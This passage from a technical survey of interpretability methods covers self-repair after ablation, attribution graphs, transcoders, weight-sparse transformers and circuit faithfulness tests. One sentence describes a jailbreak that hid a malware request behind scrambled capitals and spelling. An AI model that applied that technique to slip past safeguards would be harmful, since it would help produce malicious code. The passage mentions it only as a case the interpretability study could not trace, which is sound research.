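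In the IOI task, ablating the name movers removes the prediction of "Mary", so there is less for the negative heads to suppress. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 together accounted for 39% of the self-repair. The backup heads work differently:

| Heads | When the name movers predict "Mary" | Effect of attending to "Mary" | When the name movers are gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Attend to "Mary" more | Lowers its logit | Suppress "Mary" less |
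| Backup | Attend to "Mary" less | Raises its logit | Copy "Mary" more |

The backup heads seem to respond to information in the name movers' output other than the part that directly raises the logit of "Mary". When McDougall and colleagues removed that part, most backup heads behaved much as before. The information they respond to remains unidentified.

### Ablation as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that self-repair has a single explanation. In their account, the components that seem to compensate were already counteracting the ablated component in the intact model, in fixed proportion to its signal. Ablation weakens that signal, so they counteract it less. Testing this requires partial ablations, because full deletion gives only two points to compare.

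In one study, four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families) judged whether statements were true. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two MLP neurons (the study's "core") carried more than half of the total effect on the verdict.

Let $a$ be a core neuron's activation on a prompt and $a'$ its activation on the partner prompt, with midpoint $m = (a + a')/2$ and contrast $\Delta = a' - a$. A dose of $\lambda$ sets the activation to

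$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\Delta$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its value from the partner prompt. Overwriting the neuron with any value $v$ is therefore the same as a dose of $\lambda(v) = 2(m - v)/\Delta$.

Suppose the activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Zero ablation gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, which overshoots a full swap. On the false statement it gives a dose of +2, which strengthens the signal it was meant to remove. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average, but the dose can be large for pairs with a small contrast. Ablation with values from random prompts gives a random dose. Ahmad and colleagues argue that this produces some of the variation that others have treated as noise, though they haven't tested the idea on ordinary text.

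Their nested intervention measures what a later unit $r$ contributes at a given dose:

1. Run the model on a prompt with the core at dose $\lambda$.
2. Run it on the partner prompt with the core at the same dose, and save the activation of $r$.
3. Repeat the first run, but overwrite $r$ with the saved activation. The amount by which the right verdict's lead over the wrong one falls is the contribution $E_r(\lambda)$.

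A positive contribution supports the right verdict, and a negative one opposes it. For doses between −1 and 1, they propose the law

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is what $r$ contributes when the core carries no signal, fitted separately for true and false statements, and $\gamma_r$ is how strongly $r$ responds to the core. A component $r$ is called a counterweight if $\gamma_r$ is negative and a relay if it is positive.

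One neuron in Mistral has an average $\text{own}_r$ of −0.39 and a $\gamma_r$ of −0.40. Its contribution is −0.79 in the intact model, −0.39 at a dose of 0 and about zero at −1. An ablation that gave a dose of 0 would raise the contribution by 0.4, which looks like help, although the contribution would still count against the right verdict.

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 units downstream of the core, mostly MLP neurons. They chose the units from the weights alone, looking for outputs that promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. They fitted a line to each unit's contribution at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict the contributions at ½ and −½. The typical error was 9% of the unit's range. The slope was reliably different from zero in 68 of the 81 units, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays.

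The weights also give some indication of how strong the coupling is. Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely the direction the core writes aligns with the directions each unit reads. This alignment had a rank correlation of 0.55 to 0.82 with the size of $\gamma_r$ in the four models. It doesn't predict the sign of $\gamma_r$, and it correlates about as well with a unit's contribution in the intact model, so it is weak evidence for the law in particular.

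Ahmad and colleagues then tried the IOI task in GPT-2 small, with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Of the ten later heads in the published sub-circuit, seven followed the law, all as counterweights: head 10.7, the third name mover (10.0) and five backup name movers. Head 10.7 had a slope of −0.89, seven times as steep as the next steepest. Two other backup heads hardly responded. The response of head 11.10 was curved, but became nearly straight when the researchers controlled head 10.7 along with the core.

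Changes in the final normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in the neurons tested. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's estimate of 30%, because replacing one value with another doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream as deletion does.

### Released or switched on

A fixed counterweight and a backup that switches on can look identical under ablation. In this made-up example, three later components each respond to a signal $a$, and the table gives their contributions as $a$ weakens:

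| Component | $a = 1$ | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eraser, $-a$ | −1 | −0.75 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Gradual backup, $1 - a$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Switch that turns on below 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Deleting $a$ raises all three contributions by 1. Deleting only part of $a$ distinguishes the switch from the other two, but the eraser and the gradual backup have the same slope and differ only in what they contribute in the intact model.

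Ahmad and colleagues found nearly linear responses, which are good evidence against a switch in the components they tested. Their stronger claim, that the components were already opposing the core, fits head 10.7 and neurons like the one in Mistral, but fits the backup heads less well. McDougall and colleagues found that these heads have no large negative direct effect on ordinary IOI prompts, yet start to favour the right name after the name movers are ablated. We would also expect a negative slope from a gradual backup.

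The evidence also covers only one true/false task and ten heads in GPT-2 small. Choosing units by their vocabulary probably affected the ratio of counterweights to relays. The extra doses lay between the fitted ones, so predicting them shows that the response is smooth but doesn't show that it is exactly linear. Interpolating between neighbouring doses fitted those points about four times better than the line did, measured by squared error relative to the measurement uncertainty. Beyond a full swap, the response levels off and the law fails. Ahmad and colleagues accept that some components might be almost uncoupled from the core in the intact model and activate only under ablation.

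### Causes that are each sufficient alone

Both kinds of compensation cause trouble for any method that tests one component at a time. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) connects the problem to an old one in philosophy. On the counterfactual theory of causation, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. But suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and both hit it at the same moment. If only one of them had thrown, the bottle would still have broken, so by this theory neither throw caused it to break.

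An effect is overdetermined when two causes both produce it and either would have been enough alone. Preemption is a related case in which one cause acts first and the other would have produced the effect in its absence. For example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's breaks it before Billy's arrives. Mueller classes backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption. If the backup compensates only partially, ablating the main component still has some effect, but the backup's role can be detected only once the main component has been ablated.

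Mueller acknowledges that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The effects of components with similar roles usually add together, so each component has some measurable effect of its own.

Heimersheim and Nanda compare two directions of patching. Noising finds components that are all needed, and denoising finds components that are each enough on their own. The table below gives the value of $C$ after each patch, starting from 1 for noising and 0 for denoising. In the last row, which combines the two arrangements, patching $A$ alone leaves $C$ unchanged in both directions.

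| Arrangement | Noise $A$ | Noise $A$ and $B$ | Denoise $A$ | Denoise $A$ and $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $C = A$ AND $B$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $C = A$ OR $B$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $C = (A$ OR $B)$ AND $D$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, noising $A$ has no effect because $B$ is still there, and denoising $A$ has no effect because $D$ is still missing. We have to noise $A$ and $B$ together, or restore $D$ along with either $A$ or $B$.

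### Dependence that stops partway along a chain

Mueller also warns that effects do not always carry through a chain of causes. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder causes the hiker to duck, and ducking causes the hiker to survive, but the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Similarly, component $A$ can affect $B$, and $B$ can affect the output, without $A$ affecting the output.

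One set of conditions that rules this out requires every route from $A$ to the output to pass through $B$. Skip connections provide routes around almost any single component, so we usually can't assume that this requirement is met. Mueller therefore recommends treating an edge in a sub-circuit as a claim about only the two nodes it connects.

A search that keeps only components with a measurable effect on the output can also omit the steps that build an important intermediate result. Mueller's example is a sub-circuit of learned features that continues numbered lists in Pythia-70M. It contained a layer 3 feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing that fed into that feature. Mueller repeated the search with the feature's activation as the target in place of the model's answer. The new graph contained features for particular numbers, which fed into features for lists of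 numbers and then into features for increasing sequences. It also included a feature for numbers in citations, which may have reflected the sample of text more than the behaviour. Keeping such local links explains more of the computation, but the graph can quickly become too large to interpret.

### Searching for redundant components

Partial self-repair may not hinder a search for the most important components much. If later components make up for 70% of a large effect, the remaining 30% is usually still visible. Rushing and Nanda add that a few components matter far more than the rest, so they often still rank at the top even when their effects are greatly underestimated. Components near the cut-off are more likely to be wrongly included or left out.

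Path patching to the logits avoids part of the problem because it holds all the other heads at their clean outputs, so the backup heads can't respond. This is why Wang and colleagues could identify the name movers. Rushing and Nanda also advise against zero ablation, which changes the size of the residual stream the most, and suggest holding the normalisation divisors fixed.

Patching in both directions finds simple AND and OR arrangements. Mueller recommends a broader version that doesn't need matched prompts. The researcher ablates each component where it is active, and also gives it a high activation where it is normally inactive. A component counts as a cause if ablating it weakens the behaviour or activating it produces the behaviour.

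To find backups, one can ablate the main components and search again, as Wang and colleagues did by hand. Ahmad and colleagues describe a two-stage method by Gong and colleagues that looks for components whose ablation does more damage once the main set is removed. This method requires knowing the main set first, so it won't help find two equal causes that both looked unimportant in the first search.

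Wang and colleagues imagine an extreme case in which two complete sub-circuits run in parallel and either can produce the answer. If a search finds only one of them, that sub-circuit can reproduce the behaviour perfectly. Only ablating that whole sub-circuit in the full model would reveal the other, because the model would still produce the answer.

The general remedy is to ablate components in combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly. The 144 heads in GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Mueller suggests a greedy search, which builds up a set one component at a time, as a compromise. But if two components are perfect substitutes, ablating either one alone has no effect, so ablation gives a greedy search no basis for picking the first one.

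## Substitute models whose paths can be added up

The effects of separate paths through a transformer don't sum to their combined effect, because some of its steps are nonlinear. Some researchers therefore study a substitute model that imitates the transformer but has simpler connections between its parts. Any path they find in the substitute is only a hypothesis about the original model, so they still have to test it there.

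### Learned features as nodes

Most substitutes use learned features as nodes in place of whole components. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained sparse autoencoders on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer in Pythia-70M. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

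Each $v_i$ is a fixed direction (the feature), and $f_i(x)$ is how active that feature is. Training keeps most of the $f_i$ at zero for any one input. The error $\varepsilon(x)$ is the part of $x$ that the features don't capture, here between 1% and 15% of the variance. The equation is exact, so replacing $x$ with the right-hand side doesn't change the model's output, but it makes every feature and every error a node that we can score or ablate.

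On subject–verb agreement, fewer than 100 of these nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for half. Marks and colleagues point out that the comparison favours these nodes, because one error node can carry a whole vector of unexplained information. The circuits small enough to read were incomplete. An 86-node circuit that the team labelled by hand had a faithfulness of 0.21.

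Skip connections complicate the edges in such a graph. A feature $u$ in one layer's residual stream affects a feature $d$ in the next layer's stream directly, and also through attention and MLP features $m$, which have edges of their own. To avoid counting the same influence twice, Marks and colleagues subtract the part that goes through those features:

$$\nabla_u d \;-\; \sum_m \nabla_m d\; \nabla_u m$$

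Here $\nabla_u d$ is the slope of $d$ with respect to $u$. The remainder estimates the direct effect, but only for small changes, because the graph still contains the original MLP blocks.

### Replacing the MLP blocks

A transcoder removes that obstacle. It also has sparse features, but it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input, so it can take the block's place. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads from the stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

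$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU outputs zero for any number below a learned threshold and leaves larger numbers unchanged. Training makes $\hat y^{\ell}$ match the real MLP output while penalising active features. The Anthropic researchers trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models. In the largest versions, an average of 88 features were active per token for the research model and 235 for Haiku.

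With all the MLP blocks of the 18-layer model replaced, the most likely next token matched the original's on about 50% of test prompts. These excluded easy prompts, on which the original was at least 80% confident. Even so, a substitute that predicts a different token half the time is a poor basis for explaining the original, and small errors in early layers grow in later ones.

For this reason they build a separate "local replacement model" for each prompt they want to explain:

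1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its activations.
2. Replace the MLP blocks with the transcoder.
3. Hold the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their recorded values.
4. At every layer and position, add the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's output as a fixed error term.

On that prompt, the local model now gives exactly the same activations and logits as the original. The error terms guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way. The construction leaves the features' thresholds as the only nonlinearities.

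### Each edge is a sum over paths

Ameisen and colleagues draw the local model as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the token embeddings, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(d_s^{\ell}\big)^{\top} J_{\ell \to t}\; e_t$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source, $d_s^{\ell}$ is the vector it writes at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the direction that the target reads. The matrix $J_{\ell \to t}$ describes how the frozen model carries a signal from the source's position at layer $\ell$ to the target's position and layer. It is a sum over paths $p$:

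$$J_{\ell \to t} = \sum_p \prod_i \pi_i$$

Each step $\pi_i$ is either a skip connection, which leaves the signal unchanged, or an attention head, which multiplies it by a fixed attention weight and by the head's value and output matrices. One backward pass through the frozen model gives each source's effect on a given target, summed over all paths, so the paths don't have to be listed individually.

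A target's input, before its threshold, is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. One feature can therefore influence another in the following ways:

| Influence | Route | Where it appears in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Residual-direct | Skip connections only | Part of the edge: the source's activation times a virtual weight, which is the same on every prompt |
| Attention-direct | One or more frozen attention heads | Part of the same edge, but dependent on the prompt's attention patterns |
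| Indirect | Other features | Chains of two or more edges |

For example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In its graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each lead to features that promote the word's first letter in its correct position in the acronym, and these lead to features that promote "DAG". The word features also have direct edges to the output. These edges represent signals that attention heads carry to the output without passing through another feature.

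### Adding up the indirect paths

Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of edges, so one needs a way to find the nodes that matter. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and divide by the total for the edge's target, so that the inputs to each node sum to 1. They put the results in a matrix $A$, with a row for each target and a column for each source. The entries of $A^2$ are then the combined strengths of all two-edge chains, because

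$$(A^2)_{ts} = \sum_m A_{tm} A_{ms}$$

and $A^3$ does the same for three-edge chains. Adding up all lengths gives the influence matrix

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The series ends after finitely many terms, because edges only run forwards and no chain can be longer than the graph is deep.

Take an embedding $e$, a feature $f$ and an output logit $t$. Suppose the edges are 2 from $e$ to $f$, 3 from $f$ to $t$, and 1 from $e$ to $t$. With the nodes in that order,

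$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ \tfrac14 & \tfrac34 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ \tfrac34 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & \tfrac34 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and $A^3$ is zero. The bottom row of $B$ gives each node's influence on the logit. The feature scores ¾. The embedding scores 1, made up of ¼ through its own edge and ¾ through the feature.

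These numbers rank nodes but don't measure their effects. If the edge from $f$ to $t$ were −3, the logit's input would be $1 - 3 = -2$ instead of $1 + 3 = 4$, but $A$ and $B$ would not change. Two strong paths that cancel therefore both look important. This is the safer mistake for pruning, because a signed sum could give a score of zero to a node whose effects cancel.

The same matrix can be used to measure how much of the graph remains unexplained. If half of the feature's input came from an error term, the embedding's influence on the logit would fall to $\tfrac14 + \tfrac34 \cdot \tfrac12 = 0.625$, and the other 0.375 would come from the error. Ameisen and colleagues call the total influence of the embeddings the replacement score. A less strict measure, the completeness score, gives partial credit for each important node whose inputs come mostly from non-error nodes.

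To prune the graph, they keep the highest-scoring nodes that together hold 80% of the total influence on the output, then the edges that hold 98% of what remains. When there are several possible output tokens, a node's score is an average over their rows of $B$, weighted by probability. The pseudocode in the paper's appendix multiplies $B$ from the other side, which would give every node a score of zero. Pruning typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges, and lowers completeness by about 20%. For another acronym prompt, the default setting left 55 nodes with a completeness of 0.70, while keeping 95% of the influence left 236 nodes with a completeness of 0.87.

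### Why writing to many layers shortens the chains

In many models the residual stream grows from layer to layer, and the normalisation divisor grows with it, so a signal from an early layer would fade unless later layers amplified it. With an ordinary transcoder for each layer, each round of amplification requires a separate feature. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", this produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. A cross-layer feature can make all those later contributions itself, so the chain becomes one node in layer 1.

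For one analogy prompt, the average path from embedding to output had 2.3 edges in the graph built with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 in the graph built with one transcoder per layer. Shorter paths are easier to read and less likely to be broken by a link the transcoder failed to learn. But the original model may work through the longer path. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening one another across layers, which the cross-layer graph can't show.

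### Constrained patching

To test a path from the graph, Ameisen and colleagues change a feature in the original model and check whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts. This is awkward for a cross-layer feature because it writes to many layers. If we changed its contribution at layers 2 and 3 and let the model run normally, the change at layer 2 might alter the MLP output at layer 3, and we would count the feature's effect there twice.

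Constrained patching avoids this. It takes the MLP outputs from an ordinary run over a chosen range of layers, adjusts each one by the change in what the feature writes there, and holds the results fixed. Only the layers after the range can respond, so every knock-on effect inside the range is blocked. For example, changing the "Analytics" features has less and less effect on "DAG" once the range extends past layer 13, because the range then includes the features that promote "DAG" and stops them from responding.

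This limits what the test can prove. The researchers also keep the attention patterns frozen, so the first link in a chain is nearly certain to pass, because that edge was computed from the same fixed weights. Only the later links are really tested. If the graph shows $A$ activating $B$, which activates $C$, then inhibiting $A$ will almost certainly weaken $B$ but might not weaken $C$.

The case studies mostly passed their intervention tests. Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for "36+59=" has one set of paths for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the sum. Inhibiting the features for a last digit of 6 disrupted the last-digit paths and left most of the other paths intact. The model then answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. By the same logic, inhibiting the features for 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91.

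Over 20 prompts, the graph's estimates of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects of ablating the first, although some of that agreement comes from links that were almost certain to match. In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original model. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew with every further layer.

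### Same output, different mechanism

Ameisen and colleagues accept that the substitute might reach the same outputs as the original model by other means. Even a transcoder with no error on its training text could have learned a different function that happens to give the same results on that text. They hope that broad training data and the requirement to match every layer, not just the final output, make this less likely, and they rely on perturbation tests to address the remaining doubt.

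Those tests support short stretches of a path better than long ones. They are also coarse, because the researchers usually pushed groups of features to the negative of their normal value or beyond and reported the range of layers with the largest effect. The graphs give much finer predictions, about any feature at any layer, and most of these remain untested.

Sometimes the graph explains very little. Ameisen and colleagues tried a jailbreak prompt that hid a request for malware behind scrambled capitals and spelling. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused, but almost every node on the scrambled tokens was an error term, so they couldn't trace where the refusal came from. The graphs also contain only active features, and a feature can matter because something switched it off. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for familiar names suppress features for being unable to answer. The researchers found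 this by comparing prompts about a real person with prompts about an invented one, so here too they needed a counterfactual input.

### Explaining where attention goes

Freezing the attention patterns creates a larger gap. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", an induction head continues with "Sally", but the attribution graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" promotes "Sally". It leaves out the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt", which is how the head finds "Sally". For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the token "B" but doesn't explain how the model selected 1945 as the correct year.

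In principle the attention scores can be split up as well. If the stream at the attending and attended positions is a sum of features $a_i u_i$ and $b_j v_j$ respectively, the dot product of query and key is a sum over pairs:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i \sum_j a_i b_j\; u_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, v_j$$

Each term measures how much one feature at the attending position and one at the attended position together raise the score. One drawback is the number of pairs, which could reach 7,744 for one head and one pair of tokens if each position has 88 active features. The softmax also remains nonlinear.

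*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) developed this approach and added the results to attribution graphs, so the objection no longer applies in its original form. Part of it remains, because many heads often jointly carry a signal from one feature to another. A 2025 OpenAI paper on networks with mostly zero weights, discussed below, argues that this usually prevents the method from yielding simple attention circuits.

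Other work seeks better descriptions of the signals. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) identifies low-dimensional features that components write to tokens and that cause later heads to attend to those tokens. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits the space that queries and keys share into a few interpretable parts, such as one for categories of meaning. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tool for inspecting heads by hand.

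### Interference weights

An attribution graph explains one prompt. The virtual weights between features are the same on every prompt, so reading a model's circuits from them would be more useful. Ameisen and colleagues tried this and found that many of a feature's largest virtual weights linked it to features with no apparent relation to it. The likely cause is interference. Millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so their directions overlap, and two features can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together.

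One remedy is to multiply each weight by a measure of how strongly the two features are active together. This removed many of the puzzling connections, but it also hides inhibition, because a feature that always suppresses another is never active at the same time as the one it suppresses.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) showed that interference weights exist in a trained transformer and worsen its predictions. Their model has one layer, 2.9 million parameters and no normalisation. They replaced its MLP block with a transcoder (plus an error term) and wrote out all 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. The model correctly completes "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E", but the largest virtual weight from the token "IN" straight to the output promotes "utions". Because "utions" never follows "IN" in the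 training text, any effect this weight has makes the prediction worse.

Each weight has two scores. Effectiveness estimates how much removing the weight would change the model's predictions. Helpfulness is how much removing it would raise the loss, so harmful weights have negative helpfulness. A weight's size was a poor guide to either score. One feature is active at line breaks in computer code. Its largest positive incoming weights come from token positions, but position signals also reach it through attention with the opposite sign. The two routes nearly cancel, so looking at either one alone would be misleading. The positive weights, for instance, suggest that the feature tracks position.

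Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the model's loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But the remaining 15% is about 50 million weights, 17 times the original model's parameter count. In a random sample, nearly half the weights were at least slightly helpful on average. Turner and colleagues conclude that filtering out interference won't produce a readable model unless someone also finds a better set of nodes.

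### Networks trained with mostly zero weights

Another kind of substitute model keeps the nonlinear steps but removes most of the connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers this way on Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After each training step, they set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

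The skip connections remain, but they now link far fewer components. The residual stream has 2,048 channels, each holding one number, and each neuron can read from or write to only a few of them. The nodes are individual neurons, attention head channels, and reads from and writes to the residual stream. The edges are actual weights in the model, not virtual weights.

Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they learned a mask that kept as few nodes as possible while reaching a loss of 0.15 (about 86% probability on the right answer), and replaced each masked node's activation with its average over the training text. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. Ablating a circuit's nodes in the full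 model badly damaged the model's performance on the task.

The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges. In the first layer, two MLP neurons write to two channels. One channel is positive after any opening quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Skip connections carry both channels to an attention head several layers later. The head uses the first channel as its key, to find the opening mark, and the second as its value, to copy the mark's type.

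Another circuit determines whether the model closes a nested list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause a mistake. Very long lists did cause this mistake in the full sparse model and in dense models of similar ability.

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Larger models improve the trade-off between ability and circuit size, but Gao and colleagues struggled to keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses models with about 416 million parameters, but at most 90% of their weights are zero, compared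 with about 99.9% in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models.

### Do the small circuits describe the sparse model?

Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment on three English-language tasks. Sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits, clearly on two tasks and less clearly on the third. But pruning could also produce circuits for things the model doesn't do. In one task, the model has to continue a sentence with "he" or "she" to match a name, and the circuit for this needed about 10 nodes. When Drori changed the right answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female names, which makes no sense in English, a circuit of about 30 nodes could still get them right more than 95% of the time.

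Some circuits for sensible tasks were wrong too. In one, a head spread its attention evenly over the sentence, although in the full model it attends strongly to the name. In another test, the model had to pick the pronoun that matched the first of two people. Drori pruned on sentences where the two had different genders, so choosing the opposite of the second person's gender also worked. When both people had the same gender, the full model still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong because they relied on this shortcut.

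Drori blames the pruning rather than the sparse training. The experiments also replaced pruned nodes with zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. Drori suspects that averages would have given larger but more faithful circuits. Part of the problem is that pruning shrinks the residual stream, so normalisation magnifies what remains, as it does in self-repair. Holding the normalisation divisors at their original values made the circuits much larger.

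Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined one MLP weight at a time, without pruning. They set the weight to zero, recorded where the predictions changed, and had a language model write a rule describing those places. A weight counted as interpretable if, on new text, restoring it only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%. About 15% of the nonzero weights passed in a model from Gao and colleagues and 10% in one of Drori's, compared with 1.5% in a dense model of the same design and 0.4% in Pythia-70M. Sparse training makes individual weights easier to understand, but most still have no simple description.

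### Linking back to ordinary models

Because sparse models are so inefficient, Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to train a leading model this way. They would like to use sparse models to explain dense ones, so they train one of each together with "bridges" between them. Each bridge sits before an attention or MLP block and has two simple maps, which translate between the two models' residual streams in either direction. The models are trained so that runs that start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other match the dense model's predictions. With $L$ blocks there are $2^L$ ways to mix the two models, and training covers only the mixtures that switch once.

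In one test, the researchers changed the channel for quotation-mark type in a sparse model and translated the change into its dense partner. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well. The first result shows that a channel in the sparse model corresponds to something the dense model uses, but not that the dense model computes it along the same path.

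*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that makes a model's attention sparse. For both IOI and year completion in GPT-2, the most important heads before this training only partly overlapped with the most important heads after it. The paper treats this difference as expected, since the training was meant to reorganise the computation, but the new circuit therefore can't simply be read as an explanation of the old one.

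Deleting weights from a trained network keeps the substitute closer to the original but may not simplify it. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, pruned an image-recognition transformer and found that the circuits behind its decisions had as many nodes as before. The circuits contained far fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the network.

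## Testing whether the isolated sub-circuit is the right one

A search can return the wrong sub-circuit. Researchers usually check the result by running the sub-circuit alone and seeing whether the model still shows the behaviour, although no part of a residual network can run entirely alone.

### What the rest of the network still does

When we run a sub-circuit, its edges carry values from the current run on the clean prompt. Each component responds to the sum of all the terms in its input, so the terms from outside the sub-circuit need values too. If those values come from prompts about three unrelated people, they still encode that somebody is giving something away and that a name should come next, so the sub-circuit only has to supply the choice between the names.

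Setting the other terms to zero removes this help, but Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results. They instead replaced each term with its average over prompts from the same template, to keep the grammatical role of the word at that position. They also left the MLP blocks running, so their test of the IOI sub-circuit measures how well its 26 heads perform with all 12 MLP blocks working and the other 118 heads fixed at their averages.

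### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Write $F(C)$ for the average logit difference when sub-circuit $C$ runs in this way, and $F(M)$ for that of the full model. Wang and colleagues measure faithfulness by the gap

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

For their sub-circuit the gap was 0.46, or 13% of the full model's 3.56, so the sub-circuit reached 87% of the model's performance.

A sub-circuit can be perfectly faithful and still omit components that the model uses. Suppose three heads each output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual one, and a later block takes a majority vote. Any two of the heads reproduce the model's output. We can expose the missing head by removing one of the two from both the sub-circuit and the full model. The sub-circuit then has one vote and outputs 0, while the full model still has two and outputs 1.

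Completeness generalises this test. Take any subset $K$ of the sub-circuit's nodes and remove it from both the sub-circuit and the full model. Wang and colleagues call the remaining difference in performance the incompleteness score:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

A complete sub-circuit keeps this difference small whichever nodes we remove, because it responds to the damage much as the model does.

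Minimality requires that no node is idle. For each node $v$ there must be some set $K$ of other nodes for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. All three voting heads pass. Removing one alone changes nothing, but it changes the output once another is gone.

The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only a sample. They tried ten random subsets, each functional group of heads, and ten subsets from a greedy search for the largest gap. The gaps were small for the random subsets and the functional groups, but reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, for the greedy subsets. The best-known sub-circuit in the field therefore fails the hardest version of its own completeness test. Most of the greedy subsets mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious interpretation.

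The circuit passes the minimality test, in which every head changed the score by at least 1% of the original logit difference. That is a low threshold, about 0.04 logits, and the researchers could choose a different $K$ for each head.

They also tested a smaller sub-circuit that left out the backup and negative name movers and some of the heads that detect repetition. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, which is better than the larger sub-circuit's. But removing whole groups of heads hurt the smaller sub-circuit much more than it hurt the full model. Under the greedy search, the two sub-circuits did about equally badly.

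### One sub-circuit, many scores

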